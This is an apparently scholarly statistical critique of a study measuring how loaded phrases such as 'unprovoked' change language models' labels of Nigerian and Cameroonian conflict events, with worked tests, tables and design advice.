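A small team will miss some close calls because its coders happen to agree. If 70% of trained coders would call the raid a battle and 30% violence against civilians, three coders will all agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³) and five will all agree 17% of the time. Asking one coder how sure they are doesn't replace a second opinion. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), people judged whether a statement followed from a text or picture and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Confidence was lower on items that divided people but still fairly high, which means many people were sure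 of opposite answers.

Whether an event is a close call also depends on the instructions. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote an unclear codebook with fuller definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders on the same texts rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the humans, but Mistral 7B and another small model did worse with the longer instructions.

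Coders and models should work from the same rules. Coders with ACLED's codebook will find the looting in Waza clear-cut, but it is unclear from the category names alone whether looting counts as violence against civilians. If a framing cue flips the label of a model given only those names, the prompt may be part of the problem. Repeating the test with the definitions added would show how much of the problem comes from the prompt.

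### Rules and outside models

A rule-based screen avoids both the cost of several coders and the circularity, and anyone can check its decisions against the text. For example, the researcher could count an event as a clear-cut battle only if the report identifies two armed groups and describes fighting between them. An event would be clear-cut violence against civilians only if an armed group attacked people whom the report describes as unarmed or plainly civilian. Any report that left out a deciding fact would be a close call.

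The rule may end up relying on keywords instead of facts. Muki and Owolabi treat unidentified actors as a source of ambiguity, because it is uncertain whether they form an organised group. But one of their main examples is "An unidentified armed group shot and killed a bike rider", which is clearly violence against civilians under ACLED's rules. A keyword rule would flag this event as ambiguous and could treat the raid as clear-cut, because the army is identified and the missing fact is about the victims. If a language model checks for the deciding facts instead, some of the circularity returns.

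Another option is to screen the events with one group of models and test a different group. A researcher with only six models could choose each model's events using the other five, but then every model would be tested on a different set, and their flip rates would be hard to compare. A fixed panel of outside models lets every tested model face the same events. Nakamura and colleagues suggest excluding any model that agrees with humans much less than humans agree with each other, because it may disagree only because it can't follow the codebook. Using outside models prevents the tested model from removing its own unstable cases, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, and choosing more accurate models may make that problem worse.

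For a large collection, researchers can combine outside models with human checks to estimate the number of close calls. Suppose the models flag 150 of 1,000 reports as close calls. A researcher then checks 100 reports chosen at random and finds eight close calls that the models missed and three reports that they flagged wrongly. The models therefore undercounted by five per 100 reports, so the estimate rises from 150 to 200. Nakamura and colleagues use a similar correction. It gives a better total but doesn't identify the missed close calls, so if a framing test needs only clear-cut events, someone must still check each report in it.

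### A neutral arm in each band

A researcher can also keep all the events, sort them into bands by ambiguity and report each band's flip rate. Readers can then see whether the flips occur only near the boundary, and the result depends less on an arbitrary cut-off such as 0.3. Each band needs its own neutral arm, because close calls tend to flip more often after any change. For most of the models Nakamura and colleagues tested, small prompt changes had more effect on texts that human coders disagreed about.

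The invented figures below are for 100 clear-cut events and 100 close calls.

| Events | Neutral flip rate | Framing flip rate | Excess within the band | Excess over the pooled neutral rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut | 2% | 10% | 8 points | −6 points |
| Close calls | 30% | 34% | 4 points | 18 points |
| All | 16% | 22% | 6 points | 6 points |

The cue raises the flip rate above the band's own neutral rate by twice as much for clear-cut events as for close calls, and it flips five times as many clear-cut labels as a neutral edit does. A researcher who instead compared each band with the pooled neutral rate of 16% would wrongly conclude that framing had no effect on clear-cut events and a large effect on close calls. Muki and Owolabi avoid this error because they ran both kinds of edit on low-ambiguity events. But they report no flip rates for the medium and high bands, so readers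 can't tell how much the screen changed the results.

### Can a flip on a close call be bias?

Flips on close calls skew a dataset if a cue always changes the label in the same direction, though Muki and Owolabi set these flips aside as uninteresting. Similarly, a referee who awards every doubtful penalty to the home team is biased, even if no single decision is clearly wrong.

Suppose a dataset has 200 close calls, of which a model labels 100 as battles and 100 as violence against civilians. A neutral edit flips 30 labels in each direction, so the flip rate is 30% but the totals don't change. Adding "unprovoked" flips 40 battles to violence against civilians and none the other way. The flip rate is 20%, so the excess flip rate is -10 percentage points, yet the totals are now 60 and 140. Flip rates alone would show no sign of a framing effect, even though the number of events labeled as violence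 against civilians rose by 40%.

A model that changes its label because of the word "unprovoked" may be responding to evidence about the victims. In the earlier example, the word raised the probability that the dead men were unarmed from 40% to 67%, which made violence against civilians the better guess. But a dataset built from best guesses can still be skewed. If a model applies that label to 100 such reports, about 33 of them will really be battles, and no errors in the other direction will offset them. The count of violence against civilians in these reports will then be about 50% too high, even though each label was reasonable given the text.

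So flips on close calls can show that wording biases the data, but they can't show bias-related instability, in which a model's labels follow the wording regardless of the facts.

Nakamura and colleagues propose a way to report such data without forcing every doubtful text into a category. The researcher calculates the result twice, first counting every ambiguous text as outside the category and then counting every one as in it. Suppose 1,000 reports each describe either a battle or an attack on civilians, 200 are close calls, and 320 of the other 800 are attacks on civilians. The share of attacks is then between 32% and 52%. If the labels on the 800 clear-cut reports are right, the true share lies in that range however framing affects the labels on the close calls. Any close call mistaken for a clear-cut case makes the range too narrow, so Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a text as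 ambiguous whenever a second label is defensible, a much stricter standard than a score below 0.3.

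## What do the flip rates from Nigeria and Cameroon show?

The conflict study gives fairly good evidence that two phrases, "unprovoked" and "using excessive force", changed the labels of Nigerian events more often than neutral edits did. The evidence from Cameroon is much weaker. Its most striking figure, a flip rate of 66.7%, comes from four flips that probably concern a single event. Across all the Cameroonian edits combined, labels flipped no more often than after neutral edits. With only about 20 events per country, the test was too small to establish or rule out most of the effects it reports.

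### The models and the events

Muki and Owolabi tested six models on 1,000 events from each country, dated between 2020 and 2024. Instead of the underlying news stories, the models read ACLED's notes, which are short summaries of each event written by its researchers. The study used ACLED's published labels as the correct answers.

Four of the six are open models with no special training on conflict data: Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion). They matched ACLED's label on 62% to 70% of the events from Cameroon and 65% to 79% of those from Nigeria. The two fine-tuned models, AfroConfliBERT and AfroConfliLLAMA, matched it on 94% to 97%.

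The framing test covered far fewer events. In Cameroon, each model had 20 trials of legitimising phrases, 40 of delegitimising phrases and 60 of phrases that name a source. These counts fit 20 reports, each with one legitimising edit, two delegitimising edits and three that name a source. The counts for Nigeria fit 19 or 20 reports. The reports probably described events with low ambiguity scores on which the models had disagreed. Muki and Owolabi examined the models' stated reasons on 20 such events from Cameroon and counted 44 flips for Llama, 48 for Mistral and 68 for OLMo, the same as the three models' totals in the framing test.

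If so, the flip rates come from an unusual set of events. Models that disagree about an event are more likely to have small margins on it, so framing and neutral edits probably flip more labels here than they would among the other 980 events. A flip rate of 20% on this set therefore doesn't mean the phrase would change 20% of a country's records.

Muki and Owolabi conclude that the open models rely on cues that "prioritize how an event is framed over what actually occurred", but they describe the two fine-tuned models as "largely impervious" to changes in wording. They consider current models unfit to monitor conflicts unsupervised and want developers to test for sensitivity to framing before deployment. They also estimate that, even with the strongest models, humans would need to review about 47% of cases in Cameroon to keep accuracy above 80%.

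### Framing edits against neutral edits

The study reports flip rates separately for each phrase and for each combination of model and edit type. The number of flips behind each rate can be calculated from the rate and its confidence interval. The table adds up these counts across all six models.

| Edit type | Flips in Cameroon | Flips in Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Delegitimation | 41 of 240 (17.1%) | 46 of 228 (20.2%) |
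| Intensity | 24 of 144 (16.7%) | 18 of 252 (7.1%) |
| Action substitution | 20 of 126 (15.9%) | 19 of 216 (8.8%) |
| Negation | 12 of 78 (15.4%) | 11 of 78 (14.1%) |
| Provenance | 45 of 360 (12.5%) | 25 of 342 (7.3%) |
| Legitimation | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 6 of 120 (5.0%) |
| Actor substitution | 24 of 270 (8.9%) | 13 of 180 (7.2%) |
| Decontextualization | 9 of 204 (4.4%) | 5 of 204 (2.5%) |
| All eight types | 187 of 1,542 (12.1%) | 143 of 1,620 (8.8%) |
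| Neutral edits | 11 of 90 (12.2%) | 5 of 114 (4.4%) |

In Cameroon, the eight types of framing edit together flipped 12.1% of labels, about the same as the neutral edits (12.2%). Two of the types, actor substitution and decontextualization, rename or remove details more than they slant them, but leaving them out raises the Cameroonian rate only to 14.4%. In Nigeria, the eight types flipped labels twice as often as the neutral edits did, and delegitimising phrases account for most of the difference.

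The same counts can be split by model.

| Model | Cameroon: neutral | Cameroon: all eight types | Cameroon: delegitimation | Nigeria: neutral | Nigeria: all eight types | Nigeria: delegitimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 6.7% | 7.0% | 10.0% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 18.4% |
| Llama | 26.7% | 15.6% | 17.5% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 23.7% |
| Mistral | 13.3% | 17.9% | 32.5% | 0% | 7.0% | 26.3% |
| OLMo | 13.3% | 25.7% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 17.0% | 34.2% |
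| AfroConfliBERT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 13.3% | 6.6% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.2% | 10.5% |

In Cameroon, neutral edits flipped 26.7% of Llama's labels, more than the 17.5% flipped by delegitimising phrases. Without the neutral control, 17.5% would look like a serious weakness. Llama's flip rate was below the neutral rate for seven of the eight edit types, all but intensity. But the neutral rate is based on four flips in 15 trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% to 55%, so the lower rates don't mean that framing made Llama steadier.

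Muki and Owolabi compared each model's flip rate for each type of edit with its neutral rate. In Cameroon, none of the 48 comparisons was statistically significant. The two closest to significance, both with a *p*-value of 0.089, were for removing place names, which flipped fewer labels than the neutral edits did. The results for OLMo and Mistral with delegitimising phrases are more suggestive, since both rates are well over twice the neutral rate. But each neutral rate is based on two flips in 15 trials, and the *p*-values are 0.11 and 0.19.

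### Four flips in six trials

The phrase "violating human rights" flipped four labels in six trials, while neutral edits flipped 11 in 90. Muki and Owolabi report a *p*-value of 0.005 from Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts.

The test assumes that the phrase has no effect. In that case, the 96 trials contain 15 flips that would have happened anyway, and the six trials of the phrase are a random draw from the 96. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*, the probability that at least four of the six are flips is

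[C(15, 4) × C(81, 2) + C(15, 5) × C(81, 1) + C(15, 6)] / C(96, 6) = 4,670,848 / 927,048,304 = 0.005.

The arithmetic is right, but the trials are not independent. The number of trials for every phrase in the study is a multiple of six, and there are six models, so the six trials are almost certainly one report labeled by all six models. AfroConfliBERT never changed a label in Cameroon, so the four flips must have come from four of the other five models. They could have a common cause in that report, such as a missing fact about the victims that made the label borderline. As explained earlier, this phrase also gives a reader some reason to think the victims were civilians.

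A fairer test counts the report as one observation and compares it with the 15 neutral edits tested on the same six models. If the phrase has no effect, each of the 16 edits is equally likely to cause the most flips, so "violating human rights" has a 1 in 16 chance, or about 6%, of doing so. The test therefore could not have reached the usual 5% threshold even if all six models had flipped.

Muki and Owolabi also write that the phrase produced a "massive" shift in confidence of 54.44 points. That number is the excess flip rate, 66.67% minus 12.22%, and doesn't measure the models' confidence.

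Two other phrases reached significance in Cameroon. "Engaged" flipped three labels in six trials (*p* = 0.039), but those trials again probably come from a single report. "Brutally" flipped 11 labels in 42 trials (*p* = 0.045), probably from seven reports. The second result is more interesting because "brutally" should never change the correct label, but seven reports is a small sample.

### The stronger evidence from Nigeria

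In Nigeria, "unprovoked" flipped 24 labels in 114 trials (21.1%) and "using excessive force" flipped 22 in 114 (19.3%). Neutral edits flipped five in 114 (4.4%). Both phrases have *p*-values below 0.001.

Several features of the data support these results. The data cover about 19 reports instead of one. The two phrases differ in wording and in their place in the sentence, yet they flipped labels at similar rates. Delegitimising phrases also flipped more labels than neutral edits in all six models.

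The flips are unlikely to be a general reaction to inserted text. The provenance phrase "State-run media reported that" is longer than "unprovoked", but it flipped only nine labels (7.9%) in Muki and Owolabi's 114 Nigerian trials of it. Legitimising phrases such as "in self-defense" flipped 5.0% of labels. The provenance phrases therefore act as an extra control that is less open to the objection that the neutral edits were too short.

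Some of the 22 flips after "using excessive force" may be correct, since the phrase can change the right label for police violence. Flips after "unprovoked" are harder to justify when the event is clear-cut, but the models had disagreed about these events, and some may have been borderline.

### Comparing the two edits report by report

Muki and Owolabi did not use paired tests, although the same models labelled the same reports with both kinds of edit. The labels on some reports flip easily whatever the edit, and a paired test removes that source of variation by comparing the two edits on each report.

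The standard paired test for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's, which psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. The sign test from the section on neutral controls is its exact version. If *b* is the number of cases in which only the framing edit flips the label and *c* the number in which only the neutral edit does, the test statistic is

*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

A value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant at the 5% level.

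If each of the 19 Nigerian reports received both "unprovoked" and one neutral edit, six models give 114 pairs, with 24 flips after "unprovoked" and five after the neutral edit. If all five pairs that flipped after the neutral edit also flipped after "unprovoked", *b* is 19, *c* is 0 and *z* is 4.4. If none did, *b* is 24, *c* is 5 and *z* is 3.5. The result is significant either way, so the missing pairing is not the main problem with the Nigerian evidence.

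The choice between versions of McNemar's test matters when the sample is small. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe a study of 21 children before and after a transplant. Seven developed a breathing problem and one recovered from it. The exact test gives a *p*-value of 0.070. The mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split, gives 0.039. A framing test with seven flips under the cue alone and one under the neutral edit alone would give the same two *p*-values.

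Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios, each with 10 to 100 pairs and no true effect. The exact test's false-alarm rate never passed 3.7%, although the test is meant to allow 5%. The mid-*p* version came closer to 5% and never exceeded it. They therefore advise against ever using the exact test, and their advice suits framing tests with few flips.

### Nineteen reports or 114 trials?

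Six models read each report, and pairing doesn't account for this. If a report is easy to misread, several models may flip on it together, and those flips are not separate pieces of evidence. Statisticians call such groups of related observations clusters.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) measured whether further training changes a model's tendencies, such as whether it accepts being shut down. Kaplan wrote each of 30 questions in six wordings but counted the resulting 180 prompts as 30 independent units, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree. By the same reasoning, 114 trials of "unprovoked" on 19 reports count as 19 independent units.

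Ignoring clusters can make a result look much more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, with and without allowing for clusters. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error that allowed for clusters was 3.05 times as large as the one that ignored them. It was 1.88 times as large on mathematics problems that appeared in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on another reading test.

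Clustering matters more when the results within a cluster agree more strongly. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures this agreement. It is 0 when trials in the same cluster are no more alike than any others and 1 when they are always the same. With *m* trials in each cluster, the variance of an average is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Nobody can guess ρ from the design alone. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) reports an evaluation in which five models answered the same 100 questions about orthodontics. ρ was 0.07 for answers with any unsupported content and 0.83 for errors that could change a patient's treatment. The second value was higher partly because the scoring rules largely confined such errors to questions with a false premise. If ρ were 0.83 for flips in the conflict study, its 114 trials would carry as much information as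 22 independent ones. If ρ were 0.07, they would carry as much as 84.

McNemar's test can take clusters into account. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compares answers from patients with a rare cancer with answers from their relatives. Each pair answered several questions, so the plain test would have overstated the evidence. The study used an adjusted test, from Durkalski and colleagues, that first finds the difference within each cluster. If *bₖ* and *cₖ* are the two kinds of one-sided flip in report *k*, and every report has the same number of trials, the adjusted statistic simplifies to

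χ² = (Σ(*bₖ* − *cₖ*))² / Σ(*bₖ* − *cₖ*)².

The statistic divides the square of the total difference by the sum of each report's squared difference, so a few reports with large differences make it smaller. It must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level.

For "unprovoked" in Nigeria, the total difference is 24 − 5 = 19 however the flips are distributed, so the numerator is always 19² = 361. The denominator depends on how many models flipped on each report, which the study doesn't give. The table shows three invented distributions, each with 24 flips after "unprovoked" and 5 after neutral edits.

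| Distribution of the flips | Denominator | χ² | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unprovoked" flips 6, 6, 6, 5 and 1 labels on five reports; neutral edits flip 4 and 1 on two others | 151 | 2.4 | 0.12 |
| "Unprovoked" flips 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 on ten reports; neutral edits flip 2, 1, 1 and 1 on four others | 77 | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| "Unprovoked" flips one more label than the neutral edit does on each of 19 reports | 19 | 19.0 | 0.00001 |

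The plain McNemar test would give a *p*-value of 0.0004 in both of the first two cases. The first case is extreme and unlikely, because delegitimising phrases flipped 13 of OLMo's labels in 38 trials and only three of AfroConfliBERT's, which wouldn't happen if the models usually flipped together. Something like the second or third case is more plausible, so the effect is probably real, but a *p*-value below 0.001 overstates how certain it is.

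With so few reports, even the adjusted test is approximate. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that evaluations of language models rarely have many independent observations, since their questions are often related and their test sets are often small. It also finds that the bootstrap, which resamples the data to estimate uncertainty, performs poorly on small tests. Miller accepts normal approximations more readily, but is writing about large evaluations.

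A permutation test avoids the approximation. For each report, it subtracts the number of models that flipped after the neutral edit from the number that flipped after "unprovoked". It then reverses the signs of these differences in every combination, as if the two edits had swapped places, and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed total in either direction. For the first distribution in the table, 16 of the 128 combinations give a total of 19 or more in either direction, so the *p*-value is 0.125, almost the same as the adjusted test's. Muki and Owolabi could run this test from their own records in a few minutes.

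### Sixteen phrases and 48 cells

The study tests many phrases at once, so some low *p*-values are likely to arise by chance. If 16 phrases had no effect, and the tests were independent with a false-alarm rate of exactly 5% each, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. For the 48 combinations of model and edit type, it would be 91%. Exact tests on small samples give fewer false alarms, which lowers these chances but doesn't remove the problem.

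Holm's procedure is a common correction. The researcher sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the first by the number of tests, the second by one less than that number, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. Applying it to the study's 16 phrases per country has the following effect.

| Phrase | Original *p* | Multiplied by | Corrected *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria: "unprovoked" | 0.00016 | 16 | 0.003 |
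| Nigeria: "using excessive force" | 0.0005 | 15 | 0.007 |
| Nigeria: "killed" (negated) | 0.014 | 14 | 0.20 |
| Cameroon: "violating human rights" | 0.005 | 16 | 0.08 |

Only the first two phrases remain significant. In Cameroon, the procedure stops at the first phrase, so "engaged" and "brutally" are not significant either. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, but it keeps the same two phrases.

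Even this correction is too lenient, because it covers only the phrases in the published tables. For Cameroon, the tables list two provenance phrases, which account for 12 of the 360 provenance trials. They list no legitimising phrases for either country, though each model had 20 trials of them. The tables probably show the phrases with the strongest results.

The correction should cover every comparison the researchers ran, as Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results. In an example with nine models, Chandrahas looks only at the eight adjacent pairs in a ranking but corrects for all 36 possible pairs. After that correction, three of the eight differences are not significant. The two Nigerian phrases would pass a correction for as many as 100 comparisons if the trials were independent. If the flips were distributed as in the second row of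 the earlier table, "unprovoked" would have a *p*-value of 0.03 and fail a correction for even two comparisons.

In Nigeria, two of the 48 combinations of model and edit type were significant: delegitimation for Mistral and delegitimation for OLMo (both *p* = 0.022). Neither remains significant after Holm's correction, and chance alone would produce about two such results. They fit the result for the two phrases, but they come from the same trials and so add no new evidence.

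### Do the two countries differ?

The study's abstract gives flip rates of "up to 66.7% in Cameroon and 34.2% in Nigeria" for delegitimising phrases. The Cameroon figure is the highest rate for one phrase across all six models, while the Nigeria figure is the highest rate for one model across both delegitimising phrases. Because the two rates measure different things, they don't show that framing matters about twice as much in Cameroon.

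| What the rate describes | Cameroon | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate for one delegitimising phrase, all models | 66.7% (4 of 6) | 21.1% (24 of 114) |
| Highest rate for one model, all delegitimising phrases | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 34.2% (13 of 38) |

The flip rates by model are almost the same in both countries, and OLMo has the highest rate in each. In the comparison by phrase, Cameroon's rate is three times Nigeria's only because of the four flips that probably concern one report. For "unprovoked", which has 114 trials in each country, Cameroon's rate is 16.7%, which is lower than Nigeria's.

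Muki and Owolabi note that "unprovoked" and "using excessive force" had significant effects in Nigeria but not in Cameroon, and infer that the models weight words differently in different regions. But an effect can be significant in one country and not in the other even when the difference between the two is not significant. For "unprovoked", the excess flip rate is 16.7 points in Nigeria and 4.4 in Cameroon. A direct test of that gap, which again treats all the trials as independent, gives a *p*-value of 0.06.

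Most of the gap also comes from the controls. Delegitimising phrases flipped the four open models' labels at similar rates in Cameroon (39 of 160 trials, or 24.4%) and Nigeria (39 of 152, or 25.7%). Neutral edits flipped 15.0% of these models' labels in Cameroon (nine flips) and 5.3% in Nigeria (four flips). The phrases may therefore have had much the same effect in both countries, while the models' labels were less stable in general on the Cameroonian reports. Smaller margins could explain this, since the open models were also less accurate in Cameroon. With so few neutral flips, the difference between the neutral rates may also be due to chance.

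### How many events would be enough?

In Cameroon, delegitimising phrases flipped about a third of the labels from Mistral and OLMo, and neutral edits flipped 13%. If the true rates are 30% and 13%, the difference would matter to anyone using the data, but a test that is too small could miss it.

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent units that a test needs. With a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (its power), it is

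*n* = 7.85 × *V*/δ²,

where δ is the difference between the two rates and *V* is the variance of the difference for a single unit. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the bell-curve values for 5% and 80%. For two separate groups of events, *V* is 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.323, and δ² is 0.17² = 0.0289. The result is 88 events, and a slightly more precise formula gives 91. A researcher therefore needs about 90 independent events in each arm.

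For Cameroon, each model's comparison used 40 framing trials and 15 neutral ones, drawn from about 20 events. Even if the trials were independent, the chance of detecting a rise in the flip rate from 13% to 30% would be about one in three. So the lack of significant results there is not evidence that framing had no effect.

Pairing, which means applying both edits to the same events, can reduce the number of events needed. *V* is then the share of events that flip under only one of the edits, minus δ². If every event that flips after the neutral edit also flips after the framing edit, *V* falls to 0.141 and the test needs about 38 events. If the two kinds of flip overlap no more than they would by chance, pairing gives no advantage and the test still needs 88.

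Detecting smaller effects takes far more events. In Nigeria, "State-run media reported that" flipped 7.9% of labels, compared with 4.4% for neutral edits. A researcher would need two separate groups of about 730 events each to detect a difference of that size. Muki and Owolabi had 1,000 labelled events from each country, so they could have run a much larger test.

Running more models on the same 20 events would help less, because flips on the same report may be related. Adding phrases would have the same drawback and increase the number of comparisons. A better design would apply two or three phrases, each with a matched neutral edit, to several hundred events and publish the result for every event and model.

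### How steady are the fine-tuned models?

AfroConfliBERT changed none of its labels in 257 trials in Cameroon and only six in 270 trials in Nigeria. Its stability is the clearest difference between models in the study. OLMo changed 66 labels on the same Cameroonian edits, and that gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The exact rate is less certain. If the 257 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the flip rate would be 0% to 1.4%. But they come from about 20 reports. With no flips in 20 reports, the interval for the share of such reports where at least one of these edits would flip the label is 0% to 17%. The intervals for single edit types are wide even if each trial is counted separately. For example, there were only 13 trials of negation edits, so finding no flips is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%.

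AfroConfliBERT also flipped six labels in Nigeria, three of them in response to delegitimising phrases. Those phrases flipped 7.9% of its labels, while neutral edits flipped none in 19 trials. This difference could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as the other models' results.

AfroConfliLLAMA's flip rate was too high to call "near-zero", the abstract's description of both fine-tuned models. In Cameroon, the eight types of edit flipped 6.6% of its labels, about the same as the 7.0% for Gemma, an open model. The rate reached 14.3% for changed verbs and 12.5% for intensity markers. It would be more accurate to say that framing edits flipped its labels no more often than neutral edits did.

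Fine-tuning Llama into AfroConfliLLAMA appears to have cut flips from both framing and neutral edits by about half. In Cameroon, framing edits flipped 40 of Llama's labels and 17 of AfroConfliLLAMA's, while neutral edits flipped four and two. In Nigeria, framing edits flipped 34 and 14, and neutral edits flipped two and one. This pattern would be expected if fine-tuning widened the model's margins and made its labels more stable in general, without teaching it to ignore loaded language in particular. The neutral counts are too small to confirm that explanation.

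The test also favours the fine-tuned models in one respect. They were trained on ACLED's events and tested on ACLED's notes, which its researchers write in a consistent and fairly dry style. A word like "unprovoked" only slightly changes a kind of text that is familiar from training. A newspaper story or an army press release may use loaded language throughout, and the study doesn't test how stable either model's labels would be on such texts.

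## What do the direction and size of shifts add to flip rates?

A flip rate doesn't show which label replaced which, or how far the model's preference moved, so two models with the same flip rate can affect a dataset very differently. In this invented example, each model labels 100 reports as battles and 100 as violence against civilians, then labels all 200 again with "Unprovoked," added to the front of each report.

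| Change of label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Battle to violence against civilians | 10 | 19 |
| Violence against civilians to battle | 10 | 1 |
| Flip rate | 10% | 10% |
| Battles after the edit | 100 | 82 |
| Violence against civilians after the edit | 100 | 118 |

The first two rows form a simple transition table. A full table for ACLED's six event types would cover 30 possible changes of label. Model B's flips clearly favour one direction, by 19 to 1. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about four times in 100,000.

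The number of changes in each direction also depends on how many reports start with each label. Suppose 180 of the 200 reports had started as battles, and a model changed the labels of 10% of the reports in each group. It would make 18 changes in one direction and two in the other, even though both labels were equally stable. A transition table should therefore give rates for each starting label as well as counts.

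### Errors on unedited reports

Muki and Owolabi also measure direction, but from the models' errors on unedited reports. Their false legitimation rate is the share of events of violence against civilians that a model labels as battles, and their false illegitimation rate is the share of battles that it labels as violence against civilians.

The names imply more than ACLED's categories do. Muki and Owolabi treat battles as legitimate fighting under the laws of war, but an event ACLED codes as a battle can include war crimes. The error counts are still informative despite this mismatch.

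| Model | Cameroon: civilian violence called a battle (of 362) | Cameroon: battle called civilian violence (of 339) | Nigeria: civilian violence called a battle (of 273) | Nigeria: battle called civilian violence (of 409) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0 | 62 | 0 | 46 |
| Llama | 0 | 35 | 0 | 25 |
| Mistral | 6 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo | 6 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| AfroConfliBERT | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| AfroConfliLLAMA | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

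In Cameroon, Gemma labelled 62 of 339 battles (18.3%) as violence against civilians and never made the opposite error, an imbalance that chance can't plausibly explain. These mistakes alone would raise the count of attacks on civilians from 362 to 424.

It isn't evidence of a framing effect, though, because nobody changed the wording. Gemma may have used the everyday meaning of "violence against civilians", since its prompt gave no definitions, or it may favour that label whenever soldiers kill someone. Loaded words in ACLED's notes could also contribute, but testing that would require comparing two versions of the same note.

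In these data, models with more one-sided errors did not consistently change more labels when the text was edited. In Cameroon, Gemma had the most one-sided errors but changed only 7.0% of its labels in the framing test. OLMo's errors were much closer to balanced, and it changed 25.7%.

The direction also depends on the prompt. When Muki and Owolabi added five worked examples per category, Llama's errors on the Cameroonian reports went from 35 in one direction and none in the other to 12 and 13. OLMo's became more lopsided, going from 14 and six to 38 and three. The reports were the same each time, so these error rates describe a model with a particular prompt, not a fixed attitude towards armies and rebels.

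Both rates leave out the other four event types. In Cameroon, the models often labelled strategic developments as violence against civilians. These errors inflate that category's total, but neither rate includes them. A full transition table would include these errors.

The study's tables of flip rates don't show which label replaced which. If framing caused the 24 Nigerian flips after the "unprovoked" edit, most of them should be changes to the label "violence against civilians". If the labels changed in all directions, general instability would be a better explanation. Muki and Owolabi could determine which explanation fits from the labels they already have.

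### Shifts that leave the label unchanged

A cue can also move a model's probabilities without changing its label. Two standard measures capture such shifts. Let *P*(*k*) be the probability of label *k* before the edit and *Q*(*k*) its probability afterwards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is

KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*k*) log₂(*P*(*k*)/*Q*(*k*)),

where the sum covers all the labels. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both sets of probabilities with their average, *M*:

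JSD = ½ KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½ KL(*Q*‖*M*).

Both are zero when the edit changes nothing. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "battle" from 0.95 to 0.85, and violence against civilians is the only other label. Then

KL = 0.95 × log₂(0.95/0.85) + 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.15) = 0.073.

For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average probabilities are 0.90 and 0.10, and the result is 0.021. The table compares this shift with three others.

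| Probability of "battle" | Flip | Change in log-odds | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 85% | No | −1.21 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| 85% to 95% | No | +1.21 | 0.101 | 0.021 |
| 52% to 48% | Yes | −0.16 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 99.9% to 99.7% | No | −1.10 | 0.001 | 0.0004 |

The only shift that flips the label is the smallest in log-odds. The finer measures can also disagree with each other, as the last row shows. A fall from 99.9% to 99.7% is almost as large in log-odds as a fall from 95% to 85%, but its Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 55 times smaller. Log-odds are better for detecting whether a cue influences the model at all, while the divergences are closer to what a user of the probabilities would notice.

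The Jensen–Shannon divergence is usually easier to work with because it lies between 0 and 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence has no upper limit and becomes infinite if an edit reduces a label's probability to exactly zero. This can easily happen when a model writes its own probabilities, as in the conflict study, where some of the worked examples in the prompts assign a category a probability of 0.00.

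Neither divergence shows direction, and both are positive after almost any edit, so they need a neutral control as much as flip rates do.

### Professors and nurses

Signed regression measures direction as well as size. It suits edits that come in two opposite forms, which the researcher codes as *d* = +1 and *d* = −1. If Δ is the change in log-odds for text *i*, the model is

Δ*ᵢ* = β*dᵢ* + ε*ᵢ*,

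where ε is whatever the direction of the edit doesn't explain. In this simple form, β is the average shift in the direction of the code.

In an invented example with four reports, Δ is the change in the log-odds of "violence against civilians" over "battle". Adding "unprovoked" (+1) to two of the reports gives Δ values of +0.6 and +0.2. Adding "in self-defense" (−1) to the other two gives −0.5 and +0.1. Reversing the signs of the second pair gives +0.5 and −0.1, so β is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1)/4 = 0.3.

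Using opposite phrases also helps cancel out any general effect of adding words. If adding any words made this model more likely to choose the label "violence against civilians", the log-odds of that label would rise after both phrases. The rise would count as positive for one phrase and negative for the other, so it would cancel out if the phrases were equally common.

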